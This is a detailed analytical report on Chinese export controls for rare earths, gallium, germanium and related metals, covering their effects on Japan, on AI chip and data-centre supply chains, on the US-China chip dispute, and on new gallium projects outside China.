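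Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, found in company filings that the shortage had nonetheless begun to spread to the wider economy by July. The supply-chain firm Resilire asked Japanese companies which rare earths they had trouble buying. Neodymium was the most common answer (74%), followed by samarium (71%), gadolinium (69%), yttrium (68%), and dysprosium and terbium (62% each).

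The neodymium result is odd, because neodymium is a light rare earth that China does not require export licences for and Lynas produces in large amounts. Higher prices may partly explain it, since the Chinese price of NdPr nearly doubled in the year to June 2026. Some respondents may also have meant finished neodymium magnets, which do need a licence if they contain dysprosium. The survey measures how many buyers had difficulty, which could mean anything from paying more to running out of stock.

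### Do embargoes disappoint?

Some scholars would have predicted a milder outcome. The political scientist Eugene Gholz studied the 2010 episode in a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations and concluded that China's power over the market had been brief and hard to use. He later developed the argument with Llewelyn Hughes. They argued that when a supplier cuts off a customer, prices rise, which leads traders to resell material through other countries, users to economise or switch, and investors to open new mines. The supplier loses sales and ends up with more competitors.

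The light rare earths fit this account, but China has not really tried to withhold them. Exports of rare earth metals to Japan fell only 11% in August, and the seven licensed elements include none of the main light rare earths. Beijing has good reason not to restrict them, because Japan has priority for almost all of Lynas's NdPr. That isn't enough to credit Lynas with deterring an embargo, though, because China drew up its list for all countries in April 2025 and probably chose the elements it controls most tightly worldwide.

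The adjustments Gholz described have happened with yttrium, but on a small scale. China's total exports of yttrium oxide fell only 26% in the first nine months of 2026, to 934 tonnes. Japan had taken 887 tonnes, about 70% of the total, in the same months of 2025. China's sales to other countries rose from about 375 tonnes to 916, with more going to Germany and South Korea. Japan bought about 180 tonnes more from countries other than China, including South Korea and the United States. Some of this may well be resold Chinese yttrium. But the extra purchases replaced only about a fifth of the 869 tonnes Japan lost from China, and resale is riskier than in 2010 because China now controls re-exports.

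China's own losses are tiny, although such losses are supposed to make an embargo hard to sustain. The 869 tonnes were worth about $8 million at the Chinese price, but would have cost Japan about $1 billion at the European price. Chinese exporters also found other buyers for more than half of the tonnage, presumably at better prices.

Some Chinese companies stand to gain this time, whereas in 2010 Chinese factories complained about the stoppage. Chinese equipment makers that can't get coatings from Mitsui Kinzoku have a reason to try domestic ones, which several Chinese companies are developing. MOFCOM's guidance lets exporters sell some finished yttrium coating powders without a licence, so Japanese customers could buy the processed product from China while Japanese processors go without the raw material. A research institute of the Japanese insurer Dai-ichi Life warned in September that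 customers might do this. Switching would keep their factories open, as the market argument predicts, but would leave Japan more dependent on China.

Investment has responded cautiously to the high prices. On 9 November USA Rare Earth delivered the first yttrium oxide from its demonstration plant in Colorado, mainly for customers to test. The same day it announced a 15-year sales contract for its Brazilian mine with a price floor for neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. Yttrium, whose price had risen most, had no such price floor, so its producers still bear the risk that China will issue more licences and bring the price down.

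Gholz's argument also covers politics, where the embargo has so far achieved less. Japanese officials have lobbied Washington, but reports of their efforts mention no concession to Beijing over Taiwan. Takaichi's remark is harder to undo than the captain's detention was in 2010, and any retreat would do her far more political damage.

How long Japan can manage without Chinese heavy rare earths depends on its stocks and on how soon new plants open. Lynas's first yttrium is due in early 2028, a little over two years after Chinese shipments dried up. To last until then, Japan would have needed about 13 months of normal consumption in storage when the shipments dried up, even if it kept finding 30% of its yttrium elsewhere and cut its use by a fifth.

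## Which AI hardware materials does China control, and when has it withheld them?

Chip factories also need yttrium, which Japan ran short of in 2026. It is one of several materials from China used to build AI data centres. Some are used to make the processors, and others go into the power supplies or the lasers and cables that link servers. The harm a shortage would do varies greatly by material.

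### Yttrium in the etching chamber

Chip factories carve circuits into silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips, by exposing them to a plasma, an electrically charged gas, in a vacuum chamber. The plasma usually contains fluorine or chlorine, which remove silicon by reacting with it but also attack the chamber. Particles that come loose from the chamber can land on the wafer and ruin chips, so equipment makers coat the exposed parts with yttrium oxide, which withstands these gases very well. Saint-Gobain, a French company that sells coating powders, recommends yttrium oxide for the most exposed parts and cheaper aluminium oxide elsewhere.

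China produces most of the world's yttrium, according to *Yttrium*, Shelby Johnston's 2026 summary for the US Geological Survey. The agency estimates that mines worldwide produced 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes in 2025 and that China exported about 1,600. Most yttrium goes into ceramics and phosphors, and the share used in chipmaking equipment is not public.

A shortage would probably raise costs and slow production well before it stopped a factory. In November 2025 Richard Thurston, chief executive of Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Reuters reporters Jackson, Lampert and colleagues that production would take longer and equipment would work less efficiently, but that immediate shutdowns were unlikely. Another industry source was more worried and rated the problem 9 out of 10. In February, a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2026) found no effect on chip output yet, although yttrium cost about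 69 times as much as a year earlier. The factories were partly relying on stocks, which industry sources estimated would last one to 12 months, so their experience is weak evidence about the effects of a cut-off lasting several years.

### Silicon-germanium in the transistor

An AI processor contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. In the newest designs, current flows through several thin sheets of silicon stacked with gaps between them, and the part that turns the current on and off wraps around each sheet. To make the gaps, manufacturers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium. Silicon alone would not work because the etching would remove every layer. Many finished transistors also contain silicon-germanium, which strains the neighbouring silicon so that current flows more easily.

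The factory gets the germanium from germane gas. Tolcin's *Germanium*, another USGS summary, ranks semiconductors and solar cells behind fibre optics and infrared optics among American uses of the metal. Three layers, each 10 nanometres thick and a quarter germanium by atom count, hold about 3 milligrams of germanium on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, or about 3 kilograms per million wafers. Even if the process wasted 95% of the gas, a million wafers would need about 65 kilograms of germanium, which would cost about $350,000 as metal at the October 2025 European price of $5,380 a kilogram.

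Losing germane gas completely would probably stop production of the most advanced chips. But chipmakers need so little germanium that they could outbid almost any other user, and a gas supplier could store several years' worth cheaply as metal.

### Gallium nitride in power supplies

A data centre converts alternating current from the grid, in several steps, to the low-voltage direct current that chips need. The transistors in each converter switch on and off thousands of times a second or more and lose some energy as heat each time. Gallium nitride transistors switch faster and withstand higher voltages than silicon ones, according to USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024). They therefore allow smaller converters that waste less power.

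China made 99% of the world's primary (newly extracted) gallium in 2025, about 900 tonnes, according to Schnebele's *Gallium*. American companies reported using 19 tonnes, nearly three-quarters of it in integrated circuits. Their stocks would last about 65 days at that rate.

Power supplies use a small share of this gallium, because manufacturers usually grow a thin layer of gallium nitride on a wafer of another material, such as silicon. If gallium ran short, they could go back to silicon transistors. Their customers could still build data centres, but with bulkier equipment and higher electricity bills.

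### Lasers and glass fibre

Training a large AI model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange data. Copper cables lose too much signal beyond a few metres at high speeds, so longer links use light. A laser turns the electrical signal into flashes, an optical fibre carries them, and a detector at the other end turns them back into an electrical signal. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make the lasers from gallium arsenide for short optical links and mostly from indium phosphide for longer ones.

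Gallium arsenide lasers depend on the same Chinese gallium as power supplies. China's share falls to about half for high-purity gallium and lower for compounds and wafers, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. But companies outside China that make these products still get almost all their raw gallium from China.

China's hold on indium is weaker. The country refined 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes in 2025, or about 70%, according to Crangle's *Indium*. South Korea refined 180 tonnes and Japan 65. Refineries in South Korea, Japan, Canada, France and Belgium together could produce about 245 tonnes more than they do now. Most indium goes into the transparent coatings on flat screens, and laser makers could outbid screen makers for the metal if they had to.

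Laser makers buy finished wafers, so spare refining capacity doesn't help them if nobody outside China can grow enough indium phosphide crystal. China has required export licences for indium products since February 2025, and its exports of unwrought indium in September 2025 were 72% lower than a year earlier. Schnebele notes that indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some infrared lasers, but buyers who switch would depend on indium instead of gallium, and China controls both. A shortage of either type of wafer would delay new data centres, because servers need working laser links to train a large model together.

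The fibre itself contains germanium. Manufacturers add germanium dioxide to the glass core to raise its refractive index (how strongly it bends light) above that of the surrounding glass, so that light reflects back at the boundary and stays inside the fibre. Fibre uses about a third of the world's germanium, according to CSIS's *From Mine to Microchip*. At the 2022 level of world output, that would be about 70 tonnes a year.

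CSIS has put China's share of germanium at both 60% and 68%, while *China Has Banned US Exports of Key Minerals for Computer Chips* (Valverde-Carbonell, 2024) puts its share of primary germanium at 91%. The CSIS figures may also count recycled germanium, which could explain the gap. Valverde-Carbonell reports estimates that recycling supplies up to 30% of all germanium. If it supplied 30%, with none of that from China, 91% of primary germanium would be about 64% of the total.

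Fibre makers can't avoid a germanium shortage as easily as chipmakers can, because they need tonnes of it. They would have to pay more, and some cable would probably arrive late. The average European price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to about $4,100 in 2025.

| Material | What it does | China's share | Quantity | Likely effect of a long shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium oxide | Protects etching chambers | Most of world output | 10,000–15,000 tonnes mined a year for all uses | Higher costs and slower chip production, then possibly lower output |
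| Silicon-germanium | Forms and strains the silicon in advanced transistors | 60–68% of germanium | Tens of kilograms of germanium per million wafers | Could stop advanced chips, but only if the supply of germane ended |
| Gallium nitride | Switches current in power supplies | 99% of primary gallium | Part of the 19 tonnes of gallium used in the US each year | Bulkier, less efficient equipment |
| Gallium arsenide | Makes lasers for short links | 99% of primary gallium | Part of the same 19 tonnes, plus imported wafers | Delays to data centres |
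| Indium phosphide | Makes lasers and detectors for longer links | 70% of refined indium | A small part of 1,100 tonnes of indium a year | Delays to data centres |
| Germanium dioxide | Keeps light inside optical fibre | 60–68% of germanium | About 70 tonnes of germanium a year | Dearer and later cable |

Companies have not published how a shortage would affect their output, so the last column is a judgement based on the quantities and substitutes.

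### What chipmakers keep secret

This list is probably incomplete. Tagami, who worked at a trading house for over 30 years, argues that the uses of battery and magnet metals are well known, but few people outside chip companies know which elements a chip factory needs at which step. In Solís and Tagami, he gives the example of tungsten, which has critical uses in equipment and materials throughout the production line, yet he rarely hears anyone call for securing it for chipmaking. He thinks too few researchers know the processes well enough to say which missing element would halt a factory.

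Only two or three companies make the machines for some chipmaking steps, and they guard what they know. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Identifying choke points in the semiconductor supply chain*, Tagami adds that a government can't force companies to hand over business secrets, and that companies hesitate to volunteer this information because it might be used against them. He wants officials to promise strict confidentiality and avoid rules that penalise companies that cooperate.

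China's licence applications require exporters to say who will use the material and for what. Over several years, these forms could give MOFCOM a better picture than Tokyo or Washington has of who depends on which material.

China has required export licences for scandium, a rare earth, since April 2025. It is hard to check how much American chipmakers depend on Chinese supply. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that major American chipmakers all rely on scandium for components in 5G phones and base stations, and that no source outside China was operating. But Shelby Johnston's *Scandium* (2026) traces 89% of American imports of scandium oxide to Japan, which refines material from the Philippines. Patel may have meant the alloys and other processed forms that chipmakers buy, which the import figures don't cover. The world uses only about 60 tonnes of scandium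 oxide a year, so a few delayed licences can matter a great deal.

### Controls as moves in the chip dispute

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, partly to limit China's progress in AI. By July 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had also restricted equipment exports. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) records that on 3 July 2023 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. The rule took effect on 1 August and covered eight gallium and six germanium products, according to *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. MOFCOM said the rule was not aimed at any country, but most observers saw it as a response to the chip restrictions. The Rotterdam price of gallium rose by more than 43% within a month.

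| Date | American step | Chinese step | Status of the Chinese step in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Chip and equipment restrictions since October 2022 | Licences for gallium and germanium, to all countries | In force |
| December 2024 | 140 Chinese chip firms added to the Entity List | No gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
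| February 2025 | New tariff on Chinese goods | Licences for indium and several other metals | In force |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most of the world | Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium and scandium | In force |
| October 2025 | Entity List restrictions extended to affiliates | Wider rare earth rules, some covering foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The timing of China's December 2024 export ban strongly suggests a link to US chip restrictions. The US Commerce Department added 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to them. A day later, MOFCOM announced that it would, in principle, no longer allow exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and threatened to hold companies in any country responsible for passing them on. MOFCOM cited the materials' military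 uses.

China introduced rare earth export licences in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, as part of a wider trade dispute, but they also hurt chipmakers. In February 2026 an American official told Reuters that they thought the chip industry was "precisely" the target, because scandium licences had slowed while many other rare earth exports had resumed.

In October 2025 China explicitly linked rare earths to AI. Ten days after Washington extended the Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, MOFCOM published Announcement 61, which required licences for some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. MOFCOM would decide case by case on exports for AI research with potential military uses, and on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials to produce them. Almost every AI processor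 falls under the 14-nanometre limit. The 256-layer limit describes flash storage, which stacks memory cells in hundreds of layers, and not high-bandwidth memory, which stacks a much smaller number of whole chips. The rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them before then, so nobody knows how strictly MOFCOM would have applied them.

### Which controls cut American supplies?

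China's ban on gallium sales disrupted American supplies less than its rare earth licensing rules, which don't prohibit exports outright. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tonnes to 25 in 2025, though the ban was in force until November. The imported metal cost about 30% more per kilogram. The United States has mostly bought its gallium from Canada, Japan and Germany, which evidently kept supplying it. Consumers' stocks hardly changed over the year, so it is unclear where the extra metal went.

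American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds, to 7 tonnes, but companies bought more germanium dioxide, much of it from Canada. Combined imports of the two, measured by germanium content, fell by a quarter.

China's yttrium exports to the United States fell much further, by 95%, from 333 tonnes in the eight months before the April 2025 licensing rule to 17 tonnes in the eight months after. American buyers found some yttrium elsewhere, and their total imports for 2025 were about a third lower than in 2024. One trader outside China told Reuters that companies feared losing their own Chinese supplies if they resold to Americans, so traders had less reason to help than in the gallium case.

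The 2025 import figures don't show the disruption CSIS expected from China's gallium ban. Its 2025 brief warned that China's new resale rules would soon frighten intermediaries into dropping American customers, and that shortages could soon reach production lines. CSIS's claim that official figures understate American dependence on gallium is better supported. Including the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs, it estimates American consumption at up to 200 tonnes a year, about ten times the reported amount.

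### What did Washington concede?

After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea in late October 2025, China suspended its October rare earth rules for a year. It also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales until 27 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Exporters still needed a licence for each of these metals.

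The clearest American concession on chip controls was a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed entities. A White House fact sheet on the deal listed the suspension among the American commitments, alongside China's commitments on minerals. On 9 November 2026, after a video call between trade officials the previous Friday, the United States extended this suspension and China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, both to 10 January 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The background section of the American notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), does not mention minerals. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that MOFCOM's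 statement gave no details beyond the new date.

The evidence for a second concession is weaker. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Tagami, in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*, connects this decision to China's pause on rare earth rules. But he also offers another explanation, that Nvidia's newer chips were already at least twice as fast, so selling the H200 gave up less of the US lead. No published agreement ties the H200 to minerals. China then reportedly limited the imported chips to government-controlled purposes, which would be odd if it had given up its best leverage to get them.

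Washington also kept most of its chip controls and added to them during the truce. It tightened limits on AI chip exports days before Trump's visit to Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. China's mineral controls therefore seem to have delayed one extension of the US restrictions, and perhaps loosened the limits on one ageing chip, without reversing the policy that the 2023 licences were meant to answer.

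On 24 November 2026, China's commerce ministry nevertheless extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) attributes this restraint to Xi wanting stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and reports that Beijing was waiting to see how Washington would enforce its new chip rules.

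Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stressed that China had extended a pause in its US-specific restrictions and kept its general licensing system. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January, 17 days before the gallium suspension does. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which may make talks before these deadlines difficult.

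### The $3.4 billion estimate

In 2024, the U.S. Geological Survey estimated that American GDP would fall by $3.4 billion if China stopped all its net exports of gallium and germanium, to every country, for a year. Its low and high estimates were $1.7 billion and $9.0 billion.

The researchers began with the tonnage that would disappear. In 2022 China's net exports were 159 tonnes of gallium and 35 tonnes of germanium. They subtracted the stocks that buyers outside China could draw on, then estimated how far prices would rise and how much producers elsewhere would add. For this they needed elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. Their formula for demand is

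quantity after ÷ quantity before = (price after ÷ price before)^elasticity

The estimated demand elasticity for gallium is −0.53. If China withheld its exports, the price of gallium would rise to about 2.6 times its old level, and the world outside China would have roughly 40% less of it (2.6^−0.53 ≈ 0.6). Germanium supply would fall by only 5.5% and its price would rise by 26%, because other countries had larger stocks and more spare capacity. Stocks alone could offset the loss of 58% of China's germanium exports.

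The researchers assumed that American supplies would shrink in the same proportion. They then used a table of purchases among 405 American industries to find the output levels closest to the old ones that the remaining gallium and germanium could support. The gallium shortage alone causes a loss of $3.1 billion, and the germanium shortage alone causes a loss of $0.4 billion. The combined loss is slightly smaller than the sum because some industries suffer from both shortages. Nearly half the gallium loss falls on the semiconductor industry. Higher prices cause only about 6% of it, and the rest comes from goods that companies can't make.

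CSIS reported in 2024 that losing 30% of gallium supply could cut American output by $602 billion, a far larger figure that came from an older USGS model. That model assumed that all of an industry's output needed gallium if any of it did. The newer model applies the shortage only to the output that needs gallium. This is much more realistic for a metal used in specialised chips, so the $602 billion figure is too unreliable to use. The $8 billion in CSIS's later brief is the high case for gallium alone.

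The $3.4 billion estimate is probably too low for AI. The model uses data from 2021 and 2022, before the data centre boom, and it treats different forms of each metal as interchangeable, so it can't capture a shortage of one type of wafer. It also leaves out finished devices that American companies import. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI processors that American companies buy, and a shortage that stopped those factories would barely change the estimate.

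## How far and how soon can gallium come from elsewhere?

Gallium alone causes $3.1 billion of the loss in the Geological Survey's estimate, mainly because hardly anyone outside China produces it. The metal is not scarce, as Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes. Refineries in Australia, Europe and North America already dissolve some of it every day, but almost none of them extract it. A new source of gallium therefore needs extra equipment at a working refinery rather than a new mine. That equipment is much quicker to build than anything Japan needed for dysprosium, but somebody still has to pay for it and buy the gallium when prices are low.

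### From bauxite to pure gallium

Alumina is the oxide that smelters turn into aluminium. To make it, a refinery dissolves ground bauxite in hot caustic soda, which leaves most of the unwanted minerals behind as red mud. The solution is called Bayer liquor, and an aluminium compound crystallises from it as it cools. The refinery reuses the liquor on the next batch of ore.

Gallium is chemically similar to aluminium, so about 70% of the gallium in bauxite dissolves too. Most of this stays in the liquor when the aluminium crystallises, and each new batch of ore adds a little more. Bauxite usually contains 20 to 80 parts per million of gallium, and liquor that has been reused many times contains 100 to 300, according to AlCircle's *Gallium faces growing pressure as aluminium production shifts to recycling*. Extraction becomes economical above about 80 to 100 parts per million, according to the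 Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026), a commentary from the Colorado School of Mines.

To get the gallium out, the operators run part of the liquor through a resin that binds it, wash it off the resin and deposit it as metal with an electric current. The liquor goes back to the refinery. The Payne Institute estimates how much a refinery could recover with this formula:

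gallium = alumina output × 2.5 (bauxite per tonne of alumina) × 0.00005 (gallium in bauxite) × 0.7 (share that dissolves) × 0.3 (share recovered)

By this formula, a refinery that makes a million tonnes of alumina a year could recover about 26 tonnes of gallium. At the average American import price in 2025, $580 a kilogram, the gallium would bring in $15 million. If alumina sold for a round $300 a tonne, the refinery's alumina would bring in $300 million. An extra 5% from a by-product is too little to justify expanding a refinery, so a higher gallium price does almost nothing to raise alumina output. But a refinery that is already running could earn the $15 million from liquor it already has, without making more alumina.

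A gallium plant can also be small. Alcoa, the American aluminium company, is adding one to its Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. Mining Technology's *Alcoa to build gallium plant at Wagerup refinery* (2026) reports that the plant will take up less than 2% of the site, process about 10% of the refinery's liquor and employ 20 people. It won't require Alcoa to mine any more bauxite.

A by-product plant closes if its host closes, a weakness that a mine doesn't have. The resources minister, Madeleine King, recalled in *Speech at Alcoa's Wagerup Alumina Refinery* that Alcoa has already shut another Western Australian refinery, Kwinana. In Greece, the company now called METLEN told the price-reporting firm Fastmarkets that its gallium project depended on support for the alumina industry. Using more recycled aluminium would also reduce the amount of bauxite that refineries process.

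The metal from these plants is about 99.99% pure, but chipmakers need it much purer. In 2019, 98% of the gallium metal American companies used was 99.99999% pure or better, according to USGS. Gallium melts at just under 30°C, so refiners can melt it and let it freeze slowly, which removes many impurities because they tend to stay in the liquid.

The previous edition of the summary that Schnebele now writes estimates that refiners worldwide produced 320 tonnes of high-purity gallium in 2024 and could have produced 340. China makes about half. Canada, Japan, Slovakia and the United States make the rest, so together they can probably purify around 170 tonnes a year, with little spare capacity. This should not hold up a switch away from China, because their refineries already run largely on Chinese metal and can use Greek or Australian metal instead. But if chipmakers outside China wanted much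 more gallium than they use today, someone would also have to build new refineries.

### Why the other plants closed

China made nearly all of the world's roughly 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025. Russia produced about 6 tonnes and Japan about 3. Chinese plants could have made 1,600 tonnes, and their idle capacity of around 700 tonnes was several times what all other countries buy from them.

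China built its lead in about ten years. According to the Payne Institute, Beijing required its fast-growing aluminium companies to install equipment to recover gallium, and output of low-purity gallium rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. Most producers elsewhere stopped producing gallium during that period or soon after.

| Producer | When it stopped | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
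| Pinjarra, Australia | 1990s | Low prices and no policy support |
| Pavlodar, Kazakhstan | 2013 | Unfavourable market |
| Hungary | 2015 | Chinese oversupply |
| Stade, Germany | 2016 | Record low prices |
| United Kingdom (high-purity refining) | 2018 | Chinese oversupply |
| Ukraine | Probably 2022 | War with Russia |
| South Korea | Made about 3 tonnes in 2024, none recorded in 2025 | Not reported |

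China was only one of the causes. Well before Chinese output took off, gallium prices spiked in 2000 and 2001, companies built more capacity than the market needed, and prices fell again. The owner of the Stade plant cut production to a third of capacity and shelved a plan for a similar plant at Pinjarra, as Compound Semiconductor's *Low prices force cuts in gallium production* reported at the time. Stade closed around the time the Rotterdam price fell to $110 to $130 a kilogram, the lowest Fastmarkets had recorded.

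Chinese producers have suffered from oversupply too. In the second quarter of 2019, the Chinese price fell to around 1,000 yuan a kilogram (about $145), roughly what it cost to make the metal, and large producers cut output, according to Argus' *Low gallium demand balances production cuts* (2019). So a new plant in Greece or Australia could face very low prices even if Beijing isn't trying to undercut it.

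China also controls the best resin for extracting gallium. CSIS reports that one Chinese company, Sunresin, makes up to 90% of the world's supply, and that its resin holds more gallium and lasts longer than older methods allow. In January 2025 China placed export controls on the extraction technology, and industry sources told CSIS that resin exports had stopped. Plants elsewhere can use other methods at a higher cost. In June 2026 the American refiner Indium Corporation and the Ames National Laboratory began work on a replacement, but the laboratory was to make only up to hundreds of grams per batch, according to Semiconductor Today's *Indium Corp and Ames National Lab team to establish US gallium supply*.

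### The new projects

Four projects have money behind them and are under construction, in testing or close to their planned start. Another four are further off.

| Project | Tonnes a year | Funding | Customers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagerup, Australia (Alcoa) | 100 | US, Australian and Japanese state money | Sojitz; the governments that invest | First planned for 2026; ground broken in August 2026 |
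| Agios Nikolaos, Greece (METLEN) | 50 | €90 million European Investment Bank loan towards a €295.5 million expansion | 25% to a US technology company, up to 16% to a Japanese chemical company | Third quarter of 2027; full output in 2028 |
| Gramercy, Louisiana (Atlantic Alumina) | Up to 50 | $800 million for the whole refinery, half from the US government | None named | Pilot output expected in autumn 2026; no date for 50 tonnes |
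| Pavlodar, Kazakhstan (ERG) | 12, later 15 | $20 million | Mitsubishi | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Quebec, Canada (Rio Tinto) | 40 | Research partnership with Indium Corporation | None named | None set |
| Tennessee, United States (Korea Zinc) | 54 | Part of a $4.7 billion smelter expansion | None named | 2030 |
| Stade, Germany (Dadco) | 40–60 | None announced | None named | Restart announced in 2021, later put at 2027 |
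| Damanjodi, India (NALCO) | 10 | None announced | None named | None set |

Wagerup is the largest project and the closest in design to Japan's venture with Lynas. JOGMEC and Sojitz are again investing through a jointly owned company, and Sojitz will sell gallium to Japan and other markets, according to their lawyers, Clayton Utz (2026). In August 2025 the partners hoped to make the final investment decision by the end of that year and start production in 2026 (Automotive World, *Alcoa explores feasibility of gallium critical mineral production in Western Australia*). They wanted to produce more than 55 tonnes a year by 2028, which equalled Japan's imports from China (Yomiuri, *Japan to Start Gallium Project in Australia with Sojitz, Alcoa*).

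The American and Australian governments then joined the project, and the planned output nearly doubled. Alcoa announced the investment decision on 15 July 2026, more than six months late. Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026) puts the new capacity at 100 tonnes, about a tenth of world demand, but gives no start date. King and Ayres announced the start of construction a few weeks later in *Ground broken on landmark gallium project*.

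Industry contacts told Fastmarkets that a new gallium plant takes 12 to 18 months to bring into production. On that estimate, Wagerup would start between August 2027 and February 2028. An analyst at the French bank Natixis, quoted in Argus' *Ga, Ge production in EU needs economic case*, estimated two to three years. The original plan was to reach 55 tonnes about two years after the first gallium, so Wagerup seems unlikely to reach 100 tonnes before 2029.

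The US Department of War is investing about $174 million in equity, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*. Spread over ten years of full production, that comes to $174 per kilogram, excluding Australian and Japanese funding and the cost of running the plant. A private investor who remembered the 2016 price would not have funded it.

METLEN will probably produce gallium in quantity before Wagerup does. It mines its own bauxite, already runs the refinery and has sent samples to customers for testing. But its schedule has slipped by about a year since CSIS reported in 2025 that it aimed for 50 tonnes by 2027. METLEN says a kilogram costs less than $300 to make and that it is working towards $100, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026).

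METLEN plans to expand the refinery to 1.265 million tonnes of alumina a year. By the Payne Institute's formula, that capacity would yield 33 tonnes of gallium, not 50. Atlantic Alumina's Louisiana refinery, at 1.2 million tonnes, would yield about 32. To reach 50 tonnes, each company would have to recover nearly half of the dissolved gallium instead of 30%, or use bauxite with more gallium than average. Either is possible, but the 50-tonne figures look like upper limits.

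Semiconductor Today's *ATALCO reaches $800m in funding for alumina refinery* (2026) reports that Atlantic Alumina has built a pilot unit and expected to deliver its first gallium in the autumn. It would be the first primary gallium produced in the United States since 1987. Most of the company's $800 million in funding will go to reviving an alumina refinery that opened in 1959, so the total is a poor guide to what gallium recovery costs.

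Kazakhstan's project is small and cheap by comparison. Project Blue's *Eurasian Resources Group (ERG) to start gallium production in Q4 2026* (2025) reports that the mining group ERG offered European customers contracts of at least five years, but none had signed by June 2025. In July the Kazakh government removed a 10% export duty on gallium, according to Project Blue's *Kazakhstan lifts gallium export duties* (2025). ERG signed a long-term supply deal with Mitsubishi in December, according to the news site Mining.com.

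The other four may never produce anything. Rio Tinto and Indium Corporation extracted their first gallium in May 2025, but in a research laboratory in New York State. Korea Zinc plans to recover gallium from zinc residues, which contain very little of it and take more energy and chemical steps to process. Another company, Nyrstar, put a $150 million gallium and germanium plant in Tennessee on hold in 2023 after financing and engineering problems. Stade has produced no gallium in the five years since its owner announced the restart.

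Alcoa is a more likely source of additional metal. Its chief executive, William Oplinger, said the company could repeat the Wagerup design at other refineries if the world needed the gallium and doing so made economic sense, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*. In July 2026 Alcoa agreed to buy most of the aluminium business of the mining company South32, including assets in Western Australia, as Reuters' *Alcoa greenlights Australia gallium plant with US, Japan and domestic backing* (2026) reports. CSIS had suggested South32's Worsley refinery there as a good place for the next gallium unit.

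### How much of the demand would this cover?

American companies reported using 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025. METLEN says 50 tonnes would cover Europe. Japan used 167 tonnes in 2021 and imported 97 of them, according to Yomiuri. The American and European figures plus Japan's imports total 166 tonnes.

The four projects that have funding would together produce up to 215 tonnes, about 30% more than the 166 tonnes the three markets need, but they will not all be ready at the same time. If METLEN and ERG keep to their dates, they will supply 65 tonnes in 2028, about 40% of what is needed. Wagerup at full output would bring the total to 165 tonnes, almost exactly the amount needed, probably in 2029 or later. Rovjok, a Finnish consultancy, expects world demand to grow by 24% by 2030, which would raise the three markets' needs to about 206 tonnes. The four projects could still cover that if Louisiana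 reaches its target.

The 166 tonnes is a rough figure. It leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, which both have large chip industries, and relies on METLEN's own estimate of European demand, though METLEN has a reason to make its plant sound sufficient. But it probably includes some metal twice, for example when a European trader buys Chinese gallium and resells it to Japan.

According to Fastmarkets, Japan took 51.4% of the gallium that China exported from the start of 2022 to late 2023, and Germany took 35.2%. If Japan's share was the 55 tonnes a year that Yomiuri reports, China exported roughly 107 tonnes a year, including 38 to Germany. METLEN's figure of 50 tonnes for all of Europe therefore looks reasonable. The total also suggests that replacing China's direct exports of gallium metal would take closer to 107 tonnes a year than 166, in which case METLEN and ERG could cover about 60%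 of it in 2028.

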